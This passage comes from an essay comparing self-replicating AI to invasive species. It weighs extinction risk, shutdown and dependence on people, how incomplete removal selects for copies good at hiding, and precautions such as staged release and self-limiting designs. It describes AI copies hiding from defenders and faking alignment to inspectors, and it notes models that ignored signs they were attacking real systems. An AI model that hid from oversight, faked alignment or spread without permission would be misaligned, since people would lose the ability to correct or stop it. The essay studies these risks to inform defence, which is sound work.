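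This is a good reason to doubt that a released process would kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to expect it to kill fewer people than wars have. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population. A process that killed that many people, about 800 million, would have roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War without bringing humanity close to extinction.

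### Most releases do little harm

Few alien species are known to have caused even a local extinction, so a program that copies itself will not necessarily cause a disaster. Boudry points out that computer viruses, probably the closest thing to AI spreading out of control, have circulated for decades without causing a true catastrophe, because defenders catch up before every machine is infected.

A low risk per release can still add up. If each release independently has a probability p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n releases is

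1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, a hundred releases give about a 10 per cent chance and a thousand give 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows p for AI. Only systems that can spread without their makers' help count towards n, and they are a tiny fraction of all AI programs.

The rate for species could be too high or too low for AI. Boudry thinks AI is safer than a wild organism because people have so far controlled how AI reproduces. Companies and customers prefer obedient, helpful systems and retrain or drop the others, which he compares to dog breeding. He finds it misleading to warn that AI may be close to a moment like the 2020 pandemic, because the coronavirus behind it came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time.

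However, breeding protects people only while they control it. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that superintelligent AIs could be "a grave danger" if they reproduced without supervision and competed with one another. Most computer viruses, like the Morris worm, could not look for new ways into a machine as an AI agent can, so their record is also less reassuring than it seems.

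### Whether people could switch it off

Software runs on machines that people build, power and repair. Richards and colleagues argue that this dependence makes extinction by AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. An AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and their supply chains were automated. Each step would take years and give people a chance to intervene. They also expect a superintelligent AI to recognise that it needs people and try to preserve them.

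Software that needs people is like a parasite with one host. If it destroyed humanity, it would soon stop running. A fully automated economy would be its reservoir, because it could keep the software running without people. The growth of such an economy would therefore be a much better warning sign than any score on an intelligence test.

Software could kill a great many people without outlasting them. Richards and colleagues list three ways in which one species drives another extinct: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They conclude that AI acting alone could not cause human extinction in any of these ways. Their list leaves out disease, which is how the chytrid fungus did so much damage. An organism that an AI system helped create could keep spreading after every data centre shut down.

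People could also find it hard to switch off machines they depend on. Critch and Russell compare AI with the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to close or even regulate. They also describe ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. If hospitals, banks and power grids depended on the same computers as a harmful program, people might hesitate to disconnect them.

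Incomplete removal can make matters worse over time. *Evolvable AI* compares attempts to control an evolving program with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but favour the resistant ones. Suppose there are a million copies of a program, and 100 of them happen to be good at hiding. Each week every copy makes one more, and then defenders remove 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones:

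| After week | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 |
| 1 | 19,998 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 |

The defenders have removed nearly all the copies in three weeks, which was worth doing. But more than 90 per cent of the remaining copies are good at hiding, and the same methods will never reduce their number further. The defenders need a different method to remove the rest before a copy that hides even better appears.

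*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which people inspect AI systems and limit the reproduction of those they judge to be pursuing their own ends. An aligned system leaves m(1 − c) copies, where c is the share it loses by behaving well, and a self-directed one leaves m(1 − π), where π is the share it loses to the penalty people impose. Aligned systems leave more copies as long as π is larger than c. With m = 2, c = 0.1 and π = 0.4, aligned systems leave 1.8 copies each and self-directed ones 1.2.

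The penalty may not work as intended, because a system can also avoid it by merely appearing aligned to the inspectors, or by reproducing through channels they don't control. If human control ends, π falls to zero. In the example, self-directed systems would then leave two copies each and outgrow the aligned ones, unless people rewarded aligned systems in some other way.

### Whether a capable AI would prevent the harm

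Shipowners in 1918 could not have predicted what a few rats would do to Lord Howe's birds. A capable AI might foresee the effects of its actions much better, and might care about them. If it did both, it could be more careful than any of the people in the earlier cases, and could help people spot dangerous releases by others.

But people sometimes did foresee the harm. Officials released the wolfsnail despite the specialists' warnings because they were trying to solve a different problem. Anthropic's models likewise discounted signs that they were attacking real systems and continued with the task.

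Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argues that today's systems have no drives of their own, only narrow targets that people have set, and that fears of AI domination are therefore far-fetched. The lack of drives may well make deliberate hostility less likely, but the argument about released processes does not depend on hostility. A system with no goal beyond its target also has no reason to prevent a side effect.

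Testing before release can help but may miss rare failures. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic faults hard to find. Simple statistics support their point about rare faults. Even if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range). After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could be as high as about 0.03 per cent, or 3,000 failures in ten million uses.

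Boudry replies that breeders have always worked like this, choosing dogs by behaviour without knowing about their genes. That is true, but a badly bred dog harms only the people and animals near it, and its owner can stop it from breeding. The comparison is less reassuring for something that could spread from a single failure.

### The problem with calling it an invasion

Some biologists object to the language of invasion even for plants and animals. Chew and Carroll, in *The Invasive Ideology*, complain that people react to introduced species "as if they collectively had it in for us", and that scientists who set out to alarm the public blur their science. Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk* cites a 2018 paper by Cynthia Taylor and Bryan Dewsbury, who think military metaphors mix facts with values and encourage warlike responses. Politicians and newspapers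 have also used such language against migrants. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff argued in 2003 that it is unfair to accuse people who control introduced species of xenophobia, and that we should believe them when they say they want to prevent environmental harm. He acknowledged that the Nazis had campaigned against non-native plants.

The criticism applies to AI too. If "invasive" means harmful by definition, calling a new kind of software invasive assumes what the speaker needs to prove. Neither a plant nor a program is dangerous just because it is new or came from somewhere else. "Feral" and "domesticated" have the same problem. "Domesticated", for example, makes a system sound safe before anyone has tested it.

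The comparison is useful only where the mechanisms match. Whether a program can copy itself, what it needs to keep running, and whether it would run short of those things as it did damage are facts that people can check without calling its spread an invasion. They can't decide from ecology how much damage is acceptable or how much they should give up to avoid it, because those are questions of value.

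### Which precautions carry over

*Reply to Boudry* calls for immediate regulation on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry thinks this principle doesn't account for the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, and says that opposition led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Both sides can accept such a ban because most useful AI doesn't need to reproduce by itself, so little would be lost.

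One of the more promising lessons is to control the routes organisms travel by, because this works even when nobody knows which arrival will be harmful. For AI, the routes include internet connections in test environments, stolen passwords and rented computing power. Critch and Russell suggest that companies should have to report how they use computing power, as they already do for money and controlled substances. They cite a proposal to the US Senate that would cover clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, among other things. But inspection is harder than at a port, because software can cross the world in seconds, and a company can't recall every copy of a model once it has published the weights.

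Staged release also applies to AI systems, if each stage is realistic enough. In another of Critch and Russell's invented stories, a chatbot that advises people about stress does well in a six-month trial, and its makers then put a free version online. More than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress, and when whole groups of friends hear this, many leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial missed this effect because it didn't include groups of friends. For a similar reason, Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually. Critch and Russell also want each copy of a system to take account of how many others are running, since advice that is harmless to one person may be harmful when a million people follow it.

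A staged release is useful only if people can still withdraw the system after a bad result. Hawaii's first release was only 616 wolfsnails, but that was enough to establish a population that people could not remove.

To detect harm early, people need to know what conditions were like beforehand, as naturalists did on Big South Cape and Moorea. An AI company could likewise measure users' wellbeing before and after it introduces a product, instead of recording only how often they use it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking whether a whole system of agents has acquired enough of the ingredients of evolution to need special controls. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three possible warning indicators from ecological models.

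Self-limiting designs may be the most useful idea to borrow. The male mosquitoes released in Hawaii, for example, leave no offspring. A program could likewise be designed to need a central server's permission for every copy, or to stop working after a set date. Müller and colleagues want humans to have absolute control over AI reproduction, but any limit can fail, and a copy that lost its limit would multiply faster than those that kept it. Two independent limits would be much safer than one. If each fails in one copy in a thousand, both fail in one in a million.

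Other conservation methods don't apply to AI. Biologists can keep a species alive in zoos while they work out how to save it, and can use what they learn from one lost island on the next. People can't plan to learn from their own extinction, or from a collapse so severe that nobody can rebuild. Ecologists have also often had years to act. Bsal, for example, spreads only a few kilometres a year by itself, while a program could reach every continent in a day. But defenders can send the same software fix to millions of machines at once, and conservationists have nothing comparable for frogs.

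Boudry expects people to use obedient AIs to hunt down any that escape human control. This resembles biological control, and the wolfsnail is a reason to be careful about what these obedient AIs can do. If they could copy themselves and enter other people's computers without permission, a fault in them could be as hard to fix as the original problem. A defensive program would be much closer to the male mosquitoes if it could not reproduce and ran only where the owner had installed it.
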